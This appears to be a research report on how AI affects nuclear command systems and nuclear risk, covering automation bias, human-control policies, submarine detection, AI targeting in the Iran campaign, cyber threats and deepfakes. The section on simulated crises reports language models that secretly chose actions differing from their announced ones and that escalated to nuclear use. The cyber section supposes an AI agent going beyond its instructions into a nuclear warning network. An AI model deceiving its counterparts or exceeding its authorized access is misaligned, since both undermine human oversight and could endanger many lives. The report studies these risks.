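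This judgement, like the argument from slow replacement, implies that AI will come late to NC3. But Scharre and Depp attribute the delay to priorities, which a new secretary of defense can change much faster than the Air Force can replace a fleet of aircraft. In two of the Pentagon's favoured uses, planning and intelligence analysis, AI can also influence nuclear decisions from a separate computer. Nuclear systems may be the last to get AI, while the people who run them get it through their ordinary work. Lin gives the trivial example of officials writing papers about nuclear weapons on word processors that suggest how to finish a phrase, which almost certainly happens already.

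There is more concern about the longer term. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* anticipates a larger role for AI in supporting nuclear decisions, and notes that many experts who worry about its destabilizing effects also see possible benefits, such as in early warning. The main disagreement is over how much protection a human decision-maker provides once AI helps prepare the decision.

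### How advice can shape a human decision

A separate tool can affect a decision even when a person makes the final choice. A tool that ranks reports determines what an officer reads in the few minutes available, and a planning tool affects which options reach the president. People on a conference call can base their arguments on an estimate such as "87 percent likely" even if nobody knows how the model produced it. An adviser may also find it hard to overrule the tool, because ignoring a correct warning will look far worse afterwards than following a wrong one.

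Some arithmetic shows why a reliable tool can still mislead. Suppose that a model detects 99 percent of real attacks and mistakes only one in 1,000 harmless events for an attack. Suppose also that in peacetime one event in 100,000 is a real attack. These figures are invented, but they are generous to the model. If it reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real is:

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

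Although the model would correctly dismiss 99.9 percent of harmless events, about 99 in 100 of its alarms would be false. Hart and Goldwater reported 98 suspicious events a year for 1979 and 1980. At that rate, the model would raise a false alarm about once in ten years. Many officers would therefore never have seen it make a mistake before it reported an attack.

The same alarm would be more credible in a crisis. If officers had good reason to think that one event in 100 was a real attack, the probability after the alarm would be about 91 percent. The credibility of a warning thus depends heavily on what people believed before it arrived, and that belief comes largely from intelligence. If a model's output had led analysts to believe that war was near, a false alarm could be convincing even though the warning network contained no AI.

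Hays writes that human oversight often collapses under time pressure, complexity, overload and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. As an example of hurried decisions, he cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The Pentagon's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Because they expected an attack and misread correct data, the case is strong evidence about the effects of stress and expectation but weak evidence of automation bias.

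Laboratory work tests over-reliance more directly. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events the aid did not flag, and some followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. In a follow-up study, adding a second person did not solve the problem, which is relevant to nuclear procedures that depend on two people checking each other. The effect may be smaller in NC3, because warning officers, unlike the students, are trained for the job and have scripts and several sources of data.

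Horowitz (2026) is more optimistic. He expects automation bias to become less likely as people learn about AI and gain experience with it, and thinks that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces a country could use to retaliate after an attack. Experience should help most where people quickly find out whether the AI was right, as in maintenance. It would help less in attack assessment, where officers would see the model handle thousands of harmless events correctly but never see it assess a real attack. That experience could just as easily make them trust it too much.

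Hays recommends designing tools so that people have to think. An interface could show the trade-offs between several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, instead of asking for a yes or no. Cleared specialists could also flag and correct a model's output, with a record of every change. These measures seem best suited to planning, where people have hours or weeks. During a missile attack, the president may have only a few minutes to decide, because detecting the missiles, assessing the warning, holding the conference and sending the order must all happen during the missiles' short flight. These measures would use up some of those minutes. A quicker precaution would be for officers to record their own judgement before seeing the model's, which would at least show whether they changed their minds afterwards.

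## Rules that keep AI out of launch decisions

Old equipment would not prevent a government from letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Officers could run a model on an ordinary computer, treat its answer as the decision and send the order over existing communication links. Several governments have ruled this out, but mostly through policy statements that a later government could withdraw. The rules are fairly clear about the decision itself, but they cover the warnings, analysis and advice that come before it only vaguely or not at all.

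Equipment limits AI when AI cannot do a job because it has no processor to run on or no connection to what it would control. Engineers remove such a limit by installing new equipment, which usually takes years. A rule limits AI when AI could do the job but somebody has forbidden it. The rule lasts until its makers change it or the people under it stop obeying. Nuclear certification concerns equipment but counts as a rule, because the Air Force could waive it for a model that already runs.

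### What the United States has promised

The broadest American commitment is one sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The Biden administration promised to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The policy therefore also bars an AI from ending a nuclear war on its own authority.

In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, two former officials describe how the sentence came about. Chris McGuire, who was at the White House in 2021, suggested a promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. He remembers Pentagon officials finding the idea weird because they could not see why anyone would use AI that way. He thinks the sentence got into the review almost because they had more pressing worries. McGuire also says people misstate the policy as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly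 wrong". In his view, AI has to be used throughout NC3, where it would greatly help early warning, and the president must keep the decision to use the weapons.

The review is executive policy, so a new president can replace it without asking Congress.

Congress passed its own provision, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in December 2024 as part of the annual defense authorization act. Its two parts differ in legal weight. One is a "sense of Congress", an opinion that creates no duty. In it, Congress wrote that AI could strengthen the security of early warning and strategic communications and make planning more efficient, provided it did not make critical systems easier to compromise.

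The other part is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how the weapons work, how orders from command authorities are checked, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This is enacted law, but Congress used the word "should" and attached no penalty, funding limit or reporting requirement. Congress was much firmer over the Looking Glass replacement, when it withheld money from the Air Force.

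Section 1638 is also narrower than the 2022 policy, because it protects the human role in carrying out a decision but does not mention the actions that inform one. Encode, the campaign group that helped draft the provision, reads it the same way. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, describes the provision as allowing AI in early warning and communications while people keep the final authorization. Encode also calls it the first US policy on AI in NC3, which overlooks the 2022 review, and says that it "ensures" human control, though the provision only states what should happen.

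The Congressional Research Service's January 2026 summary of the subject cited the 2022 review and section 1638 but no later rule. General Cotton repeated the policy to the Senate in March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term. This suggests that the policy outlived the Biden administration, although a commander's testimony carries less weight than a presidential directive.

### What other governments have promised

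On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior director for arms control, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for a couple of years to get this statement. He counts the matching sentence as a win but would not call it an agreement. The statement is simpler than the American policy and covers less. Either country could let AI assess an attack and draft the response without violating it, as long as a leader approved the draft.

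Britain and France made a broader promise in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The wording is close to that of the American policy, and like that policy, the promise is a national position that each government can revise.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution proposed by Mexico. It demands human control and oversight of all NC3 systems, including those that use AI, so it covers more than the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not legally binding. According to *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, 118 states voted for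 it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

| Government | Declared limit on AI | Vote, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Against |
| United Kingdom | Nearly the same as the American limit | Against |
| France | The same as the British limit | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision | Abstained |
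| India | Humans should take the decision | Abstained |
| Pakistan | A warning about military AI without human control, not specific to nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Russia | None cited in the resolution | Against |
| Israel | None cited in the resolution | Against |
| North Korea | None cited in the resolution | Against |

The votes are a poor guide to what these governments think about human control. The United States, Britain and France voted against a demand that largely matches their own policies. RSIS reports that they objected because the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. The best-known American objection, that the UN was moving towards "a global governance regime" for AI, comes from the American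 explanation of its vote on a different, wider resolution about military AI, which Klare (2025) quotes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Some states without nuclear weapons also had doubts about the text. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted how much Mexico had conceded to win over nuclear-armed states that still did not support it. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address the issues specific to ensuring human control over nuclear weapons.

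India stated its position more plainly in October 2026, when its delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In that autumn's debate, Pakistan warned about AI that picks targets on today's battlefields. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* also reports the American view that the UN is the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence".

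A binding international rule keeping AI out of launch decisions does not look close. After years of talks on conventional autonomous weapons, countries pledged in November 2026 to keep discussing new rules for two more years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, held every five years, is where nuclear-armed states answer to the others, and it failed to reach consensus in May 2026.

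### Whether the rules cover an AI summary

During a crisis, a model might condense forty intelligence reports into one page that the head of Strategic Command reads before advising the president. Section 1638 and the US–China statement do not cover this use. The American, British and French policies might, because they apply to actions "critical to informing" a decision.

The most sensible reading of the United States' promise is that software may process information, but a person must make each judgement on which the decision depends, such as the finding that an attack is under way. The strictest reading would require a person to carry out every step that contributes to the president's picture of events. The United States would then have broken its promise on the day it made it, since computers already filtered warning data before officers saw them. The loosest reading would require only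 that a human president make the final decision, but then the word "informing" would add nothing.

Whether a summary contributes to such a judgement depends on its subject. One could ask whether the president would probably have decided differently if the summary had been wrong, and whether anything else would have exposed the mistake. A summary of fuel stocks would rarely matter that much, but one on whether an adversary is preparing to attack often would, so a person would have to judge that question instead of just passing on the model's answer.

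Reading the page may not be enough for that. If the model left out a report that the adversary had announced a missile test for that morning, a commander who studied every line would have no way to notice. An analyst who read the originals could catch the omission, but reading forty reports at two minutes each would take 80 minutes, or 20 if four analysts split them. Twenty minutes is manageable in a crisis that builds over days, but after a launch alarm it would use up most or all of the warning time, which is at most half an hour.

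The policy therefore probably covers the important summaries without forbidding them, and it does not specify how much checking a person must do. A commander who relied on a summary alone could claim to have complied. RSIS lists the meaning of human control and what counts as oversight among the questions governments still have to answer.

### Old equipment without rules, new equipment with them

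The table gives a judgement for several jobs that AI might do in the United States under two hypothetical cases. In the first, every rule, including certification, disappears tomorrow and the equipment stays as it is. In the second, every satellite, radio and aircraft is new, but today's rules still apply. "Within a year" means that engineers could get something running in that time, which is a much lower standard than making it reliable.

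| Job for AI | No rules, old equipment | Today's rules, new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize reports for commanders | Within a year | Allowed, if a person makes the critical judgements |
| Propose war plans | Within a year | Allowed on the same condition |
| Filter warning data on the ground | Within a year | Allowed after certification |
| Filter warning data aboard a satellite | Waits for new satellites | Allowed after certification |
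| Reroute orders around a jammed link | Mostly waits for new links | Allowed after certification |
| Declare an attack without an officer's judgement | Within a year | Forbidden, on the sensible reading of "informing" |
| Decide to use nuclear weapons | Within a year | Forbidden |
| Launch without crews | Waits for new switches and locks | Forbidden |

Dropping the human-in-the-loop policy would let AI take on only two more jobs that today's equipment could support, declaring an attack and deciding how to respond. Using AI for summaries and war plans doesn't require that change, and certification is the main obstacle to using it for filtering on the ground. But declaring an attack and deciding how to respond are among the most dangerous jobs on the list. A president could hand over the authentication codes and tell officers to send whatever order the model chose. Old equipment would still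 require two people to act at the end, but the message their crew received would look like any other, so they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

If all the equipment were new, the rules would forbid AI from doing three of the eight jobs. The other five would need at most certification and a person to make the critical judgements. The rules offer some reassurance about a machine launching missiles, but much less about a president acting on a misleading warning or bad advice.

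### How durable the rules are

Rules are arguably the weaker limit, mostly because a president could withdraw the 2022 policy in an afternoon, while replacing equipment takes years. American positions on military AI have already changed quickly. Klare reports that the United States voted for the wider UN resolution in 2024 and, after a change of president, against a similar one in 2025. Rivalry could also weaken the rules. *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, warns that fear of falling behind might push them into a race to put unproven AI into NC3.

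People who expect the rules to last usually cite law, military culture and leaders' fear of losing control. Law is the weakest of the three. Only Congress can repeal section 1638, but the section contains no penalty for ignoring it. An administration that did so would face hearings and perhaps a budget fight.

Culture is a better reason to expect that AI will stay out of launch decisions. The Pentagon officials found McGuire's proposal weird because they could not imagine wanting to automate those decisions, not because they had a plan to do so. The norm existed before anybody wrote it down, so it would probably survive the loss of the written version, at least for a while. Many officers trained in two-person procedures would also resist an order to hand the decision to a model.

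Fear of losing control, which the AI Frontiers commentary stresses, may be an even stronger motive, because it does not depend on trusting anyone else. It would explain why governments that agree on little else have made similar promises without a treaty requiring them. But the same fear can sometimes favour automation. A leader who expects to die in a surprise attack may want retaliation to happen anyway, which was the purpose of Russia's Perimeter system.

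The view that the rule will last is more convincing for the launch decision itself, at least in the United States, where the rule could easily outlast most of the equipment now in service. The part of the policy about informing a decision is much weaker, because culture and fear do little to protect it. Officers are used to computers in warning systems, and a president who receives a clearer briefing is unlikely to feel less in control. Congress has even encouraged the use of AI in warning and planning.

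This part could fail even if the published policy stayed the same. A staff that checks every AI summary against the original reports this year might check one in ten next year, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that making the promises real would require understanding how each country's military is integrating AI, which he called "a well-kept secret".

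## How AI can change nuclear risk from outside command systems

AI can affect the risk of nuclear war without entering NC3. A navy can use it to look for missile submarines, an air force can use it to choose targets faster, and an intruder can use it to break into a network. This casts doubt on the third premise of the argument from slow replacement, that AI changes nuclear risk mainly by entering NC3. The premise is hard to refute, though, because nobody can measure how much risk each route adds. The evidence is also uneven, since commanders already use AI to plan conventional strikes, but there are so far more forecasts than results on using it to find submarines.

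### The search for submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear-armed states deter a first strike by making sure that some of their weapons would survive it, and most do this by hiding the weapons. Ballistic missile submarines hide under the sea, and trucks move missiles among roads, forests and tunnels. An adversary that could find nearly all of them at once might hope to destroy them. The state that owns them might then keep them on higher alert, let junior commanders launch them or plan to fire at the first warning. Each of these responses makes a mistaken or unauthorized launch more likely.

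At sea, AI would mostly help by processing sound from passive sonar, which only listens. A trained model might pick out a faint pattern that older software misses. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined this use of AI along with quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. He thinks it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

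Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software has limited effect. A detector that catches more submarines also raises more false alarms, and background noise and the way sound travels keep changing. He argues that processing generally cannot make up for quieter submarines. Passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking despite better sonar, and nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. Warmer water may shorten the ranges further. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated sound in the North Atlantic and the Western Pacific and found that detection ranges fall in most areas.

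The size of the ocean makes false alarms a serious problem. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. Suppose a sensor network covered 30 million square kilometres, far more than any navy's sensors cover now, and checked each 100-square-kilometre section once an hour. It would make 7.2 million checks a day. Even with one false alarm per million checks, it would raise about seven a day, and somebody would have to send a ship or aircraft to investigate each one.

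An attacker would also need to find every submarine at the same time, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If the attacker had a 90 percent chance of tracking each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would track all ten at once only about 35 percent of the time.

Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect than American ones, so they stay in protected waters near home, called bastions. Stefanick argues that new sensors and underwater drones will probably help the defenders of these waters more than the hunters, because a navy can install and maintain equipment more easily near its own coast. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

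China is working on a network it calls Transparent Ocean. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that the network would combine seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft, satellites and an AI layer known as the "Deep Blue Brain". He judged that most of it was still in research and prototyping, and said that the difficulty of communicating underwater makes an AI-enabled transparent ocean unlikely. He still considers the network a growing threat to American submarines near China. Detecting submarines there is a much smaller task than finding missile submarines in the open Pacific.

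Some engineers expect greater progress in detecting submarines. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, writes that the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* describes the traces a submarine leaves in the water's chemistry and biology and in the Earth's magnetic field. These traces are real, but measuring one close to a submarine is much easier than detecting it at a useful distance for weeks, including in bad weather. Sanchez and Stefanick are more convincing because they consider what an attacker would have to achieve with the data. But they are also forecasting over decades, and a new kind of sensor could prove them wrong.

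AI probably helps more on land, where analysts have long had more satellite images than they can study. An executive of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. A trained model can search the images in time to be useful, but it cannot find a launcher that no satellite has photographed. If a launcher moves at 40 kilometres an hour and satellites pass every 30 minutes, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. With a pass every ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Finding launchers therefore depends heavily on the number of satellites, and the launcher's owner can still use tunnels and decoys.

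Using AI to hunt for nuclear forces does not depend on new NC3 equipment, but it does depend on sensors, satellites and underwater vehicles, which can also take years to build. Progress may therefore be slow, though not because NC3 equipment is old.

### Fear of a capability that may not work

AI built to track nuclear forces could weaken nuclear stability before it can find anything. Geist and Lohn (2018), two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, made this argument in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, which looked ahead to 2040. They examined tracking systems and AI that advises leaders on escalation, and concluded that AI could weaken stability "even with only modest rates of technical progress", partly because of how adversaries might perceive it. A contemporary summary, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018),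 reports that they thought AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take enormous risks.

A simple model shows how belief alone could do this. Suppose that a leader receives a warning and has to choose between launching and waiting. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war for nothing. Waiting during a real attack might mean losing the weapons. If the leader considers the first mistake ten times as bad as the second, and *s* is the believed chance that the weapons would survive an attack, launching looks better only when the probability that the attack is real exceeds:

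10 ÷ (11 − *s*)

A leader who gives the weapons a 95 percent chance of surviving would need to be 99.5 percent sure of the attack before launching. If reports about an enemy's AI lowered that estimate to 20 percent, the leader would need to be only 92.6 percent sure. The accepted chance of being wrong would rise from 0.5 percent to 7.4 percent, about 15 times as much, even if the enemy's AI did not work. Real leaders don't decide by formula, and most would regard a mistaken launch as far more than ten times worse. Giving a mistaken launch more weight raises both thresholds, but fear for the weapons still lowers the certainty needed.

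AI can easily cause this kind of fear. Inspectors can count missiles, but outsiders can learn little about how well a secret model works, and both its owner and its seller may exaggerate its abilities. Missile defence provides a precedent. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American defences, although those defences could stop only a small attack.

Later work has weakened the case that this capability is coming soon. If Sanchez and Stefanick are right, governments have little reason to fear for their submarines, but that helps only if leaders and their advisers believe it. Stefanick notes that a state must be confident in its submarines and also convince its adversary that they would survive. Beliefs can also make leaders more cautious. Horowitz observes that uncertainty about where undersea systems are, and what they carry, can restrain a rival.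 A 2025 experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control. That could strengthen deterrence, but it also gives governments a reason to advertise automation they would be wiser not to build.

No government is publicly known to have raised its nuclear alert level because of an enemy's AI. Geist and Lohn described a plausible danger, but nobody yet knows how large it is.

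### Faster conventional war

A conventional war could turn nuclear if one side destroyed something the other needed for its nuclear forces. Radars, communications satellites and command posts often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An air force might bomb a command post to stop conventional missiles, and the defender might see the strike as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. AI lets planners strike more targets in less time, so they could hit more of these sites before anyone had considered how the other side would interpret the attack.

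The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best evidence of this speed. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines data from many sources, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike them. CSIS reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

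Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that officials confirmed the use of Maven in the campaign, and it counts 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that AI tools had reduced tasks from hours or days to seconds and that people made the final decisions. He did not identify the systems, according to DefenseScoop.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less certain. CSIS says that Anthropic's models have supplied Maven's language functions, so Claude's presence in the system is fairly well established. The Washington Post made the stronger claim that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* traces the newspaper's account of Maven's targeting to three people familiar with the system. The Washington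 Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* points out that the military's published fact sheets do not mention Maven, though they warn that they omit some capabilities. For the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, CSIS can cite only press reports that the Pentagon used Claude through an unnamed Palantir system, and what the model contributed is not public.

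Even the confirmed figures show only how fast the United States can strike. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the figures can't show how a nuclear-armed enemy would react. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, so AI may have contributed less than the total suggests.

The war in Ukraine is a better test of how Russia reacts to such attacks, and it gives some reason to doubt the danger. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and strategic bombers at several air bases in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to see these attacks as the start of a nuclear strike. It would have more reason to if the United States attacked the same targets.

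AI could also make planners more careful. If planners marked every site with a known nuclear role, Maven could block any strike on those sites from being sent to a pilot until a senior commander approved it. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, users compare options by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Adding a check for nuclear links would be technically simple, but planners would have to know which sites have them, and an enemy has good reasons to keep that secret.

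The same problem exists at sea. A navy that hunts attack submarines near a bastion may unintentionally threaten the missile submarines there. Stefanick cites advice that the United States consider limiting operations against Chinese missile submarines, even if this reduced its conventional advantage. AI would worsen the problem if it brought more hunters into those waters, or if it sometimes mistook a missile submarine for an attack submarine when classifying contacts.

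AI can raise nuclear risk through conventional military operations even if NC3 systems are not replaced, and the United States has already fought a war with these AI tools. Planners had accepted the danger before AI was involved. In 1986, American naval strategy openly called for attacks on Soviet missile submarines throughout a war. AI adds speed and scale to that danger.

### Stopping missiles before launch

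Some operations deliberately target nuclear missiles before launch. The Pentagon calls them "left of launch" because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, the term goes back to a 2014 memo by the heads of the Army and Navy and now covers cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. AI could help find the launchers and predict when their crews would fire. An enemy that expected such an attack would have reason to disperse its missiles early or launch them sooner.

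The New Republic argues that the AI used in the Iran campaign is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. It infers this from government documents, contracts and remarks by commanders, and the claim cannot be confirmed from the campaign. The magazine's main example is Rhombus, which sells forecasts to governments and has a $200 million Air Force contract for software that supports strategic decisions. Rhombus's system reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

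That is a success rate of 78 percent, but it shows little about how well the system would predict a nuclear launch. The total may mix easy predictions with hard ones. Someone who had predicted every morning since 10 August 1945 that no one would use a nuclear weapon in war that day would always have been right, but the forecast would have been useless as a warning. A leader who struck first, relying on a 78 percent forecast, could easily start the war the strike was meant to prevent.

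Forecasting could also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say their software helped ease a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which observers could have mistaken for nuclear preparations, was something else. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because better information can show that a fear is unfounded as well as reveal a real threat.

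### Cyberattacks

An intruder could raise nuclear risk by blocking or altering a warning, or by delaying an order. An intrusion that disables nothing could also raise the risk. If a government discovered foreign software in a network that carries its warning data during a crisis, it would not have time to be sure that the software was there only to spy, and it might assume that an attack was about to begin.

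AI can reduce the skilled labour needed for such an intrusion. Language models write and debug software, and the same abilities help an intruder find flaws in code and write programs that exploit them. Developers and government institutes usually measure these abilities by giving a model practice targets, such as a simulated company network, and recording how far it gets.

Success on a practice target does not show that a model could break into NC3, because outsiders have no realistic copy of a nuclear warning network to test it on. Isolating the network would stop most intruders, but not necessarily a supply-chain attack, which comes through software the victim trusts. If a government ordered an agent to spy on an ordinary military network, the agent might also go beyond its instructions and enter a network used for nuclear warning. The other side would have little reason to believe this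 was an accident.

AI helps some attackers more than others. The governments most able to threaten NC3 already employ skilled hackers, so AI may mainly make them faster. Weaker states and criminal groups gain more, though an isolated network would still be very hard for them to attack. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, at least in software they can update.

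Attackers can use AI without waiting for new NC3 equipment, but modernization could temporarily increase exposure to AI-assisted attack, even if the new equipment is better built. Old systems such as SACCS will lose some of their isolation and obscurity as they move to modern network connections.

### False information and AI advice

Leaders also learn about a crisis from television, phone calls, social media and their own staff, so a false report can influence them without passing through a warning network. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a fake news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story was plain text on an obscure website, and Israel publicly called it false.

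Generative AI makes convincing fake video, audio and documents cheap to produce. A forged recording of a general ordering an attack would not launch weapons by itself, but it could persuade officials that war was near and make them more likely to believe a false alarm. Fakes could also cause leaders to dismiss a real message, such as an enemy's televised promise to stand down.

So far, no publicly known nuclear alert has resulted from an AI fake. In March 2022 somebody circulated a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, he denied it quickly, and it had no visible effect on the fighting. Governments can also check suspicious footage through their intelligence services and direct lines to one another. These defences would work less well if the fake were convincing and appeared a few minutes before a decision.

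Bad advice could reach a leader just as easily. Geist and Lohn used the phrase "trusted adviser" for AI that helps a leader decide how far to escalate. That was largely hypothetical in 2018, but an aide can now get such advice from an ordinary language model, without any new NC3 equipment. The quality of the advice is harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from simulated crises.

### Language models in simulated crises

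In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

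The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Because each model also played one game against itself, the percentages appear to be based on only 14 results per model.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

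Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical weapons, which it did in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the moves at the nuclear level, so threats did not work well.

Payne's design accounts for some of the escalation. His program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these replacements, and the rate of tactical nuclear use may include accidents too. The instructions also encouraged boldness by giving one side a risk-tolerant leader and, in one scenario, telling the players that their opportunity might not come again.

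Nuclear use was far rarer in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It put 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, to eight American and Chinese models. The study varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

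GPT-5.2 was in both studies, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole contrast. Some of it arises because Payne's study counted games and the other counted answers. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one use, which is still only half of Payne's figure. The rest of the difference probably comes from opponents who strike back, deadlines, accidents and the aim of winning.

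The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31 percent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. By contrast, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported an earlier experiment in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. That experiment covered other kinds of foreign policy and used older models, so the two results may not conflict. Still, the difference is a reason not to attribute a fixed character to "AI" from any one test.

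These simulations are weak evidence about governments. No government has proposed to let a language model take the president's role, and a model that picks an option from a list has no city, family or career to lose. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. Neither he nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to people, so neither study can show whether human experts would have been more restrained. Developers have also since replaced most of the models tested.

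The studies are more useful as a check on AI advice, where their most worrying result is inconsistency. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the questions. DeepSeek's model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 42 percent of them when only the order of the choices changed. An aide who asked such a model once would get a confident recommendation and might never learn that asking again would have produced a different one.

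## Replacement cycles in Russia, China and other nuclear states

The premise that governments replace NC3 equipment over decades fits Russia's warning satellites well but its radars less well. It barely applies to China, which is building much of its warning system for the first time. Slow replacement in one country does little to protect the others, because a mistaken launch by any nuclear state would endanger the rest.

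Outsiders know less about these systems than about American ones. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) trust their estimates of Russian forces more than their estimates for China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, but less than those for the United States, Britain and France. These estimates mostly cover warheads and launchers. Satellites can photograph a launcher but not a computer in a bunker, so claims about any country's command equipment deserve less trust. Kristensen and colleagues also warn that published reports often repeat one another's figures, and that many of these figures come from the US military, which tends to favour worst-case estimates.

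### Russia's warning satellites

The Soviet Union accepted its first warning satellites, called Oko, for service in December 1982. A second type was in use from 1996, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Design and operation of the EKS Kupol system*. Hendrickx writes in *EKS* that Russia kept launching both types until the early 2010s, largely using leftover Soviet hardware, because the economic crisis of the 1990s had ruled out a new design.

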